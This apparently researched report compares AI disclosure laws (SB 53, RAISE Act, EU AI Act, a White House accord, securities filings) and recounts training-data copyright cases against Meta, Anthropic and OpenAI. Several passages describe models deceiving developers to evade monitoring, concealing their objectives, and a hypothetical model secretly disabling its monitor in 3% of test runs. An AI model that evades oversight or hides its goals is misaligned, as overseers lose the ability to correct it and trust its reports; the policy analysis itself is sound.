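| US securities law | Facts that matter to investors | The public | Before selling shares, then regularly | Immaterial contract terms that the company keeps private | Investor lawsuits and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission |

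### The documents SB 53 makes public

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

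Outsiders can often estimate a developer's revenue, but Google and OpenAI have declined to publish how much computing power they used for particular models. A developer near the threshold could say the law doesn't cover its model, and nobody outside could check. The legislature seems to have noticed this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

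A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Readers can therefore compare two versions and look for the reason anything was removed.

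The developer must also follow its framework, but it writes most of the standards itself. California can fine a developer for skipping a specific test it promised to run before every release, but it is almost impossible to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing". Developers therefore have a reason to make their promises vaguer. A watchdog has accused OpenAI of breaking a specific promise when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

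A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow their framework. Developers can put all this in a system card, so the lack of a separate document called a transparency report doesn't show that they broke the law. The report doesn't have to cover training data, because California covers that in AB 2013.

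SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban could matter more than the reporting duties when a public summary is much more reassuring than the company's internal documents, but someone would have to see those documents to discover the difference.

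### Conditions for redaction

SB 53 lets a developer redact information only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Embarrassment, fear of a lawsuit and ordinary confidentiality contracts don't justify redaction on their own. A developer that cites a contract would have to show that it protects something on that list. Privacy counts only if a law requires the developer to protect it.

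The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published document, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. An explanation such as "We removed the prompt that defeated this safeguard, because attackers could reuse it" would be adequate and would give the reader a claim to test, while a black box marked "confidential" would probably fall short. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

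The law requires large developers to publish *summaries* of their risk assessments, so a developer can avoid these redaction rules by leaving a bad result out of the summary. An omission isn't a redaction, and the developer doesn't have to mark or explain it. It might make the summary misleading or too thin to comply with the law, but the attorney general would have to discover it before acting. It's therefore worth checking these reports for missing tests as well as blacked-out text. The developer's framework is a good source of tests to look for.

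### Incidents and internal risks

The developer has to report an incident only if it meets the definition of a critical safety incident. The California Legislature included four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
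4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain actions by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

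Many events that people would call serious don't fit these headings. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model wouldn't qualify under the first heading if nobody was hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably have to qualify under the fourth. A developer that filed no report may therefore have broken no law, even if the public would have wanted to know about the event.

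A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's reporting form must have space for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend its report later, so it can't fairly use an unfinished investigation as an excuse for missing the 15-day deadline.

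Models that a developer uses only inside the company don't need a transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it has told the office about in writing.

Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists can't get them through a records request. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 it must also produce an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

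### What employees can disclose

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power over the matter, but the law doesn't list journalists as recipients. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

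If an employee proves that reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections apply to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The definition of a critical safety incident is broader here than in the reporting rules. It includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage, and it isn't limited to frontier models. So an employee's job could include handling an event that the developer has no duty to report.

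### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the governor had approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law.

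Much of the Act now resembles SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final Act omits the outside audit requirement and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

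New York is clearly stricter than California on incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* says developers will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after identifying it, compared with 15 days in California. The state's attorney general can sue large developers over missing reports or false statements, but private citizens can't sue under the Act. A developer that reports to New York in three days will find it hard to argue that it needs two weeks to report the same facts to another regulator.

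### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Under the template, developers list the main types of data source and give the size of the data in broad ranges. They also list the top 10% of the internet domains their crawlers collected data from, ranked by volume of content, though small companies can list fewer.

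That list is more specific than anything in the summaries OpenAI and xAI have posted in California. xAI argued that naming a site like Justia would help its rivals, but if Justia were among its top domains, xAI would have to name it under the European template. A developer that publishes a domain list in Europe has little reason to call the same list a trade secret in California. A missing summary may not be due yet, depending on when the model was released. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the model's European summary isn't due until August 2027.

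Most of the other information goes only to regulators. Developers must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training data, computing power and test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

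Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. This weakens any developer's argument that it can't safely give information to the AI Office, but it means the public may never see what the office receives.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. Under its safety chapter, they send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk and make an initial report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that haven't signed must still obey the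 Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer. It can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points centred on internal controls and independent audits. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an independent committee of the board review progress reports on their controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*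 (2026) adds that the accord covers protection against models gaining unintended access to computer systems.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. It could still let more people in and around each company learn of bad news, especially once the companies hire their auditors. A reader can ask a signatory who its auditor is and whether the auditor may publish anything.

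### What share prospectuses revealed

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, part of a registration document called an S-1. The company is liable for false statements and for leaving out facts that investors would need. Two AI developers became subject to these rules in 2026, one through its parent company.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, published its IPO filing in May. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* calls it the first audited public look at how the merger had changed SpaceX's finances. The AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX also had to discuss the abuse of its image generator. Reuters had already seen a version of the filing, described in *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026), in which SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets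 because of investigations. PC Gamer quotes a passage in which SpaceX acknowledged that the allegations included sexualised images of minors.

Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that SpaceX has reserved about $530 million for probable litigation losses, partly because of complaints about such images. Accounting rules require a reserve when a company considers a loss probable and can estimate it. That makes the figure very informative, and most system cards contain nothing comparable.

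The filing also revealed the previously secret price that Anthropic agreed to pay for SpaceX's computing power. According to Gizmodo, the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and Elon Musk had already announced the deal itself. Anthropic has described information about computing as commercially sensitive. That may be true, but a supplier's duty to its investors can override a customer's preference for secrecy.

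A prospectus can still leave out awkward facts, including public ones. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter from SOC Investment Group complaining that SpaceX hadn't mentioned Musk's post saying xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". No court has found that the omission was unlawful.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The public version appeared on 26 October, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November. Much of the filing's important new detail concerned money and control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. He thinks a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

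The filing's warnings about AI itself were mostly familiar, since Anthropic has long been vocal about such dangers, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mowshowitz thinks the filing considerably understates the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about risks to people other than investors. This is largely because securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt the investment. A prospectus is much more useful for finding out about lawsuits, suppliers and spending than about test results.

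OpenAI has also filed confidentially for an IPO (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but as of early December 2026 it doesn't appear to have published a prospectus. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have filed public reports for years.

### A failed safety test under each regime

Suppose a large developer tests whether a new model will secretly switch off the software that monitors it. The model does so in 6 of 200 test runs, or 3%, and any rate above 1% is a failure under the developer's framework.

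In California this deception isn't a critical safety incident, because the developer designed the test to elicit it. If the model did the same thing during ordinary coding work, and this showed materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have 15 days to report it. Deception during a test of something else, such as coding ability, might also count, since the exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deception.

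If the developer's engineers are already using the model and the test is part of an assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, the developer has to send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The public can't obtain that summary. If the developer then releases the model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require the published summary to include the figure of 6 in 200, so the developer might write that the model "occasionally interfered with monitoring" and that it had added safeguards. It couldn't honestly write that the model had passed. If it abandons the model instead, SB 53 doesn't require it to publish the result.

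The other regimes produce different results:

- **New York:** from January, the developer will have to publish a transparency report if it releases the model. If an event does qualify as an incident, the deadline will be 72 hours.
- **European Union:** the result belongs in the technical documentation, which the AI Office can demand. A developer that signed the code should also cover it in its report to the office before selling the model. Nobody has been harmed, so it isn't a serious incident, and the training data summary wouldn't mention it.
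- **White House Accord:** an auditor or the board committee might see the result, but the commitments don't appear to require anyone to publish it.
- **Securities law:** the developer must disclose the failure only if it matters to investors, perhaps because it delays an important product. A general warning that models "could" evade monitoring may not be enough in that case. US courts have found that describing a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised can mislead investors.

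So the developer might give the exact failure rate to two governments and an auditor, never publish it, and still comply with every rule. To judge whether the developer is hiding the number, a reader can check whether the model is on sale, what the developer promised in its framework, and whether it said in its published summary that a test failed.

### Room for minimal compliance

Legal minimums are low partly because the important terms are flexible. The developer initially decides whether an assessment is "material", whether its summary is adequate and whether a redaction is "necessary". California has no routine way to check those decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

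The fines are also small. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $127,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum fine for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of revenue. The law doesn't specify whether each day of delay counts as a new violation. It also sets no fines for frontier developers below the $500 million threshold, even though they must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents.

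Europe's maximum fine is much larger. At 3% of turnover, it would be about $2 billion for Anthropic if the company kept earning at the same rate for a year. Developers deciding how much to disclose should care far more about that fine, provided they believe the Commission would impose it. Companies may worry more about bad publicity, and about a false statement being used against them in a lawsuit, than about California's fine.

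This affects how much weight a reader should give the claim "we comply with all applicable laws". The claim may well be true, and it is relevant if someone has accused the developer of breaking the law, but it is very weak evidence that the developer had a good reason to withhold a particular result.

### The case for confidential reports

The legislature kept incident reports confidential because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A report might describe a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed, or one that other companies share. Confidentiality can also make reports more candid. If a developer expects the press to quote its first account immediately, it has a reason to wait, consult its lawyers and interpret the definition of a reportable incident as narrowly as possible, which would leave regulators with less information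 and delay what they do receive.

These are good reasons for a private first report, but SB 53's exemption from public-records requests has no end date, so a report could stay confidential long after the developer has fixed the problem. The annual report only partly remedies this. There are so few large developers that readers may guess which company an anonymised incident involved, and the state may leave out details to prevent that. The law doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own account in the meantime, so the exemption doesn't justify withholding one.

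Keeping the rules of a confidential review secret is much harder to justify. In September 2026 a coalition asked the White House, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to release its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports a June executive order. Publishing such a framework could show what the government examines and who may see the results without exposing any developer's test data.

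## Training data: what lawsuits brought out

Authors and publishers have sued Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI for copying their work without permission. The cases have brought out emails, testimony and sworn statements about training data that the companies had kept private, and readers can compare these with what each company said earlier. The documents aren't a fair sample of developers' secrets, because plaintiffs ask for material that might help them win. They contain a lot about pirated books and very little about ordinary commercial secrets such as filter settings.

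### How descriptions of book data shrank

OpenAI and Meta both used to name the book collections in their training data, and both stopped.

| Model | Date of paper | How the developer described its books |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-1 | June 2018 | BooksCorpus, about 7,000 unpublished books |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | May 2020 | "Books1" and "Books2", of 12 billion and 55 billion tokens |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | March 2023 | Named no book collection |
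| Meta's LLaMA | February 2023 | Project Gutenberg and Books3, 4.5% of the training mixture |
| Meta's Llama 2 | July 2023 | Named no book collection; "publicly available" sources |
| Meta's Llama 3 | July 2024 | Named no book collection; "a variety of data sources" |

Project Gutenberg offers books that are out of copyright. Books3 was a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ones.

Fear of lawsuits is the obvious explanation for secrecy about training data, and in Meta's case the evidence is good. TechCrunch reported in February 2025 that a Meta product manager had discussed, in internal messages, how to reduce the legal risk of training on Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that gives away pirated books. One suggestion was: "We would not disclose use of Libgen datasets used to train." The timing of Llama 2's release is weaker evidence. Three authors, Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and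 Christopher Golden, sued Meta on 7 July 2023, citing the LLaMA paper's mention of Books3, and Meta released Llama 2 eleven days later. Meta had probably drafted the Llama 2 paper before the suit, so the timing alone proves little.

The explanation fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI published the GPT-4 report three months before authors first sued the company. It already knew the risk of lawsuits, because programmers had sued over its coding software. But OpenAI also gave competition as one of its two reasons for leaving details out of the report, and that probably explains much of what is missing.

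OpenAI had been vague about the books it trained on even earlier. In the GPT-3 paper, it called the datasets Books1 and Books2 "internet-based books corpora". The authors suing OpenAI allege that both datasets came entirely from LibGen and that OpenAI's staff called them LibGen1 and LibGen2 (Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection to Discovery Order*, 2025). If they are right, OpenAI was obscuring the source three years before any author sued it, though it may already have been worried about copyright.

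Meta's experience gave other developers a reason to disclose less. The company had voluntarily named Books3 as a source of its training data, and authors used that disclosure against it in their lawsuit.

### What a developer has to prove in court

A developer can't refuse discovery merely because a document is secret. Judges usually limit who can see the document instead.

| Stage | Effect | What the developer has to show |
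|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The other side gets relevant material | To refuse: that the material is irrelevant, or that producing it would be out of proportion to its value |
| Protective order | The parties can use the material in the case but can't publish it | Good cause, though the two sides often agree on an order in advance |
| Sealing | The public can't read a document filed in court | In California's federal courts, "good cause" for minor motions and "compelling reasons" for motions that could decide the case |
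| Privilege | Neither the other side nor the public sees the communication | That it was between a client and a lawyer, stayed confidential, and was for the purpose of legal advice |

A "confidential" stamp on a document is little help in judging a secrecy claim, because under most protective orders each side stamps its own documents. A sealing decision is much more informative, because the company has to give its reasons to a judge who can read the document and has no stake in the result.

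Plaintiffs can also question a company under oath through an employee who speaks for it. *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition* (Wang, 2026) explains that the company must prepare this witness with whatever it can reasonably learn from documents and other staff. The witness's answers bind the company, and even "I don't know" can bind it. A company that tries to protect a fact by sending someone who doesn't know it therefore risks damaging its own case.

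### Kadrey v. Meta

Lawyers for the writers suing Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* obtained internal company documents through discovery and used some of them to support a request to amend the complaint. Meta asked Judge Vince Chhabria to let it black out significant portions of the related briefs, and he refused on 8 January 2025. In the Northern District of California's *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (2025), he called Meta's request "preposterous" and concluded that its purpose was "to avoid negative publicity". He saw nothing in the briefs that competitors could use, with one doubtful exception.

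Chhabria's evidence was a message that Meta had wanted to seal. In it, an employee warned that any media coverage of Meta using "a dataset we know to be pirated, such as LibGen" might "undermine our negotiating position with regulators". This harm to Meta was real, but it had nothing to do with competitors. The public also had an interest in Meta suffering it, since regulators would presumably negotiate better if they knew the facts.

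The doubtful exception was a document title beginning "Fair-Use Lib". Chhabria said that Meta could redact the title only if it filed a detailed declaration explaining "precisely how" disclosure would harm it competitively. He ordered the parties to file everything else in the briefs unredacted by the end of the day, and said he would unseal all the material if Meta made another unreasonably broad request. He also compared Meta's conduct to that in an earlier privacy case, in which he had sanctioned Facebook and its lawyers.

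The next day Hixson (2025), a magistrate judge on the same case, wrote in *Order re Request for Redactions* that he was concerned Meta's proposed redactions to one of his orders were "excessive or entirely unwarranted".

Meta's next request was much narrower. On 13 January, Meta (2025) withdrew its sealing requests for ten exhibits and asked to black out only parts of 14 others. It wanted to protect three kinds of information:

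- information that it had promised third parties to keep confidential
- employees' email addresses
- random strings of characters in file paths and web addresses, which might help intruders find the files

Each of these protects a recognisable interest, and none would have hidden what Meta's employees said about piracy. Meta could have made this request at the start.

*Order on Sealing Requests* (Chhabria, April 2025) later let Meta redact the names of companies it was partnering or negotiating with, and of other parties to licensing deals. It did not let Meta hide its spending on generative AI, its estimates of AI revenue or the descriptions of the deals. A developer that refuses to say anything about its data licences because the suppliers' names are confidential is therefore claiming more secrecy than Meta got.

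The documents Meta tried to hide were embarrassing, but Meta still won the main copyright argument. In the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, from June 2025, Chhabria also granted Meta's own motion for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. He decided that Meta's training on these authors' books was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. He stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments and that he wasn't declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

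### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic had described Claude's training data only in general terms before a group of authors sued it in 2024. Judge William Alsup set out the details in an order of 23 June 2025. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, at least five million books from LibGen in June 2021, and at least two million from another pirate collection in July 2022. It kept the copies in a central library, including some it had decided not to train on.

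In 2024 Anthropic began buying millions of printed books. It had the bindings cut off, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, as was scanning the books that Anthropic had bought, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Each side in the OpenAI litigation now quotes the part of his order that supports its case. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites his view that training is "among the most transformative" uses that many people will ever see. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his description of piracy as "inherently, irredeemably infringing".

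Papers unsealed later show that Anthropic also wanted to keep the scanning quiet. In January 2026 The Washington Post quoted an internal planning document about the programme, Project Panama: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Anthropic may have expected publishers to object, rivals to copy the idea, or readers to dislike the destruction of books. The company was secretive about both downloads that a judge thought unlawful and a scanning project that he thought lawful, so outsiders could not have used its silence to tell which was which.

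In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) calls it the biggest copyright settlement so far and describes it as payment for training on pirated works. But Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, and the claims heading for trial concerned how Anthropic got the books and why it kept them.

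The potential damages were far larger. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or $72 billion for 480,000 works. A jury was very unlikely to award that much, but the figure gives an idea of the legal risk in disclosing the use of pirated books.

### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

The cases against OpenAI are in a federal court in Manhattan. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most disputes about evidence. The plaintiffs are book authors, including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, and news publishers led by The New York Times.

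In its September 2026 memorandum, OpenAI acknowledges training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on compilations of LibGen books. It says it trained none of the other models at issue, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on material downloaded from LibGen.

The memorandum describes the GPT-3 data as a mixture "from the public Internet". On its web page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI similarly says that its models are trained on "publicly available data". Pirated books on an open website are publicly available in this sense. Developers often use the same phrase in their training data summaries, and it doesn't imply that they had permission to use the data.

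The number of books OpenAI took from LibGen, a pirate site, is still secret. In the public copy of their September brief, Class Plaintiffs refer to "millions of books", but the exact figure is blacked out. A rival would gain very little from learning it years later. The redaction may only mean that OpenAI marked the figure as confidential and no judge has reviewed it yet.

OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2 in mid-2022, before the authors sued. Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, traces how its explanation changed:

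- **March and April 2024:** OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use".
- **January 2025:** An OpenAI lawyer, Michael Trinh, testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's counsel told him not to answer further questions.
- **May 2025:** OpenAI told Wang that it would not stop the authors from asking about non-use.
- **June 2025:** It tried to withdraw the 2024 statements and replace them with versions that didn't mention non-use.
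- **July 2025:** It said that it didn't believe there were any reasons for the deletion that weren't privileged.

The authors allege that OpenAI deleted the datasets while they were still in use, to cover up piracy. According to a New York Daily News report carried by ArcaMax, Wang noted that these were the only training datasets OpenAI said it had ever deleted.

In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege, partly because it had given one reason for the deletion and then refused to discuss the rest. But she rejected the authors' argument that the messages weren't privileged because they were meant to further or conceal a crime. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025) called this "cold comfort" for OpenAI, which still had to hand over the messages.

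OpenAI appealed to Stein. At a hearing in January, he told the company that its wavering was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But in February he set aside Wang's ruling. He reasoned that "non-use" was an ordinary fact that revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI hadn't waived anything by disclosing it. He also thought OpenAI had been consistent in claiming privilege over communications with its lawyers, although he called one of its later statements "inartful" and criticised its counsel for stopping Trinh from answering a question about unprivileged facts.

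OpenAI could keep its lawyers' advice secret only by promising not to argue that its staff believed they were acting legally. It thereby gave up a chance to lower its damages, which a court can reduce to $200 per work if a defendant proves that it infringed copyright innocently. OpenAI had to make the promise because a company can't rely on its state of mind in court while hiding the legal advice that shaped it. Outside court, a developer can assure journalists that it always acted in good faith and still refuse to release its lawyers' advice, so the assurance deserves little weight.

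The public still doesn't know why OpenAI deleted the data. Stein's ruling lets OpenAI keep its reasons secret, but doesn't establish that they were innocent. Some evidence favours OpenAI. Wang privately read a sample of the communications and didn't find enough to suggest that they were part of a crime. OpenAI also recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say the recovered versions are incomplete.

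Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce most of the other internal messages and emails it had claimed were privileged, because they didn't qualify as legal advice. Some were about deleting LibGen material and others were about ways to get more books. Staff conversations aren't privileged just because they are about a legal risk.

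### The privacy of ChatGPT logs

The news publishers requested a sample of 120 million user conversations with ChatGPT to find out how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI removed identifying details from those conversations, then refused to hand over the full 20 million.

OpenAI argued that almost none of the conversations were relevant to the case. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), it said courts don't let people suing Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. It wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a "pretext".

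OpenAI's concern was reasonable, but its alternative would have let the company, as the defendant, decide which conversations were relevant. The publishers also needed the conversations that showed no copying, because they couldn't calculate how common copying was without them.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed her order on 5 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), he found that she had sufficiently weighed users' privacy against the logs' relevance. Ars Technica reports, citing OpenAI, that the publishers can search the logs but can't copy or print anything that isn't directly relevant. OpenAI also complains that the publishers and Wang relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case. OpenAI says this set no precedent.

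OpenAI produced its first version of the sample in December 2025. The company had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, according to a July 2026 motion by News Plaintiffs (2026). At a hearing, Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a week later.

In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). She told the two sides to agree on how to de-identify these conversations too (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). She also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's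 journal.

OpenAI has since used conversation logs in its own defence. It says in its September memorandum that at most 0.00007% of them reproduced content from the authors' books, which in a sample of 20 million would be 14 conversations. If that is right, the kind of evidence OpenAI resisted producing helps its case against the authors. The news publishers dispute how representative the sample is. They say OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the conversations originally selected, because of deletions and a processing error.

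### Whether OpenAI could search its data

In September 2024 OpenAI told Wang that it did "not currently have tools to search" its training datasets efficiently. She therefore had it set up a secure room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. In May 2025 OpenAI employee Vincent Monaco said in a court declaration that the company also had no mechanism for searching a large set of ChatGPT logs for specific content.

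Monaco testified on OpenAI's behalf in January 2026 about how the company prevents its models from reproducing text, including an internal effort called Project Giraffe. He had prepared for two to five hours and had spoken only to lawyers. Wang counted more than 40 uses of "don't know" in his answers and more than 200 objections from OpenAI's counsel. In April she found that Monaco was not properly prepared and that his evasive answers and the objections had impeded the questioning. She did not find that OpenAI had deliberately concealed anything, and wrote that the cause of the poor answers was unclear. She postponed a decision on sanctions and expected a second session to fix the problem.

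After that session, the publishers filed a motion for sanctions on 9 July. News Plaintiffs allege that:

- OpenAI had built tools to search conversations as part of Project Giraffe, and had already used them to look for the publishers' content
- it already held 78 million de-identified conversations while telling the court that preparing 20 million would be slow and expensive
- it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and some of the deletions continued after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them

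The New York Times and other publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially and systematically reproduced their work. A lawyer for the Times says OpenAI "lied" to the court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

Outsiders can't check the central allegation, because the most important parts of Monaco's testimony are blacked out in the public copy. Showing that a search tool existed might not settle the matter either. OpenAI told the court in February 2025 that the Giraffe tool didn't work in a way that matched the publishers' request. For example, a tool built to notice copied passages as ChatGPT writes them might be little use for finding every old conversation involving one newspaper. Deleting conversations can also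 be innocent, since users ask for it, but that wouldn't excuse breaking a court order.

An OpenAI spokesperson told O'Brien and Noveck that the allegations were "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade people's privacy. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI formally replied in August that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence, and that the publishers wanted to avoid having to prove their case.

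Wang told both sides in July to propose a schedule for their briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). She doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026. OpenAI's web page covers developments up to the end of October and mentions no ruling, but it also leaves out Wang's criticism of Monaco's preparation, so it is weak evidence that she hadn't ruled by then. The larger question of fair use was also undecided in early November. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported then that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling.

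Plaintiffs withhold information too. OpenAI says on the same page that opposing lawyers cited a study without disclosing that they had funded it, and that they withdrew it in October after the court granted OpenAI's motion.

### Secrecy claims that succeeded

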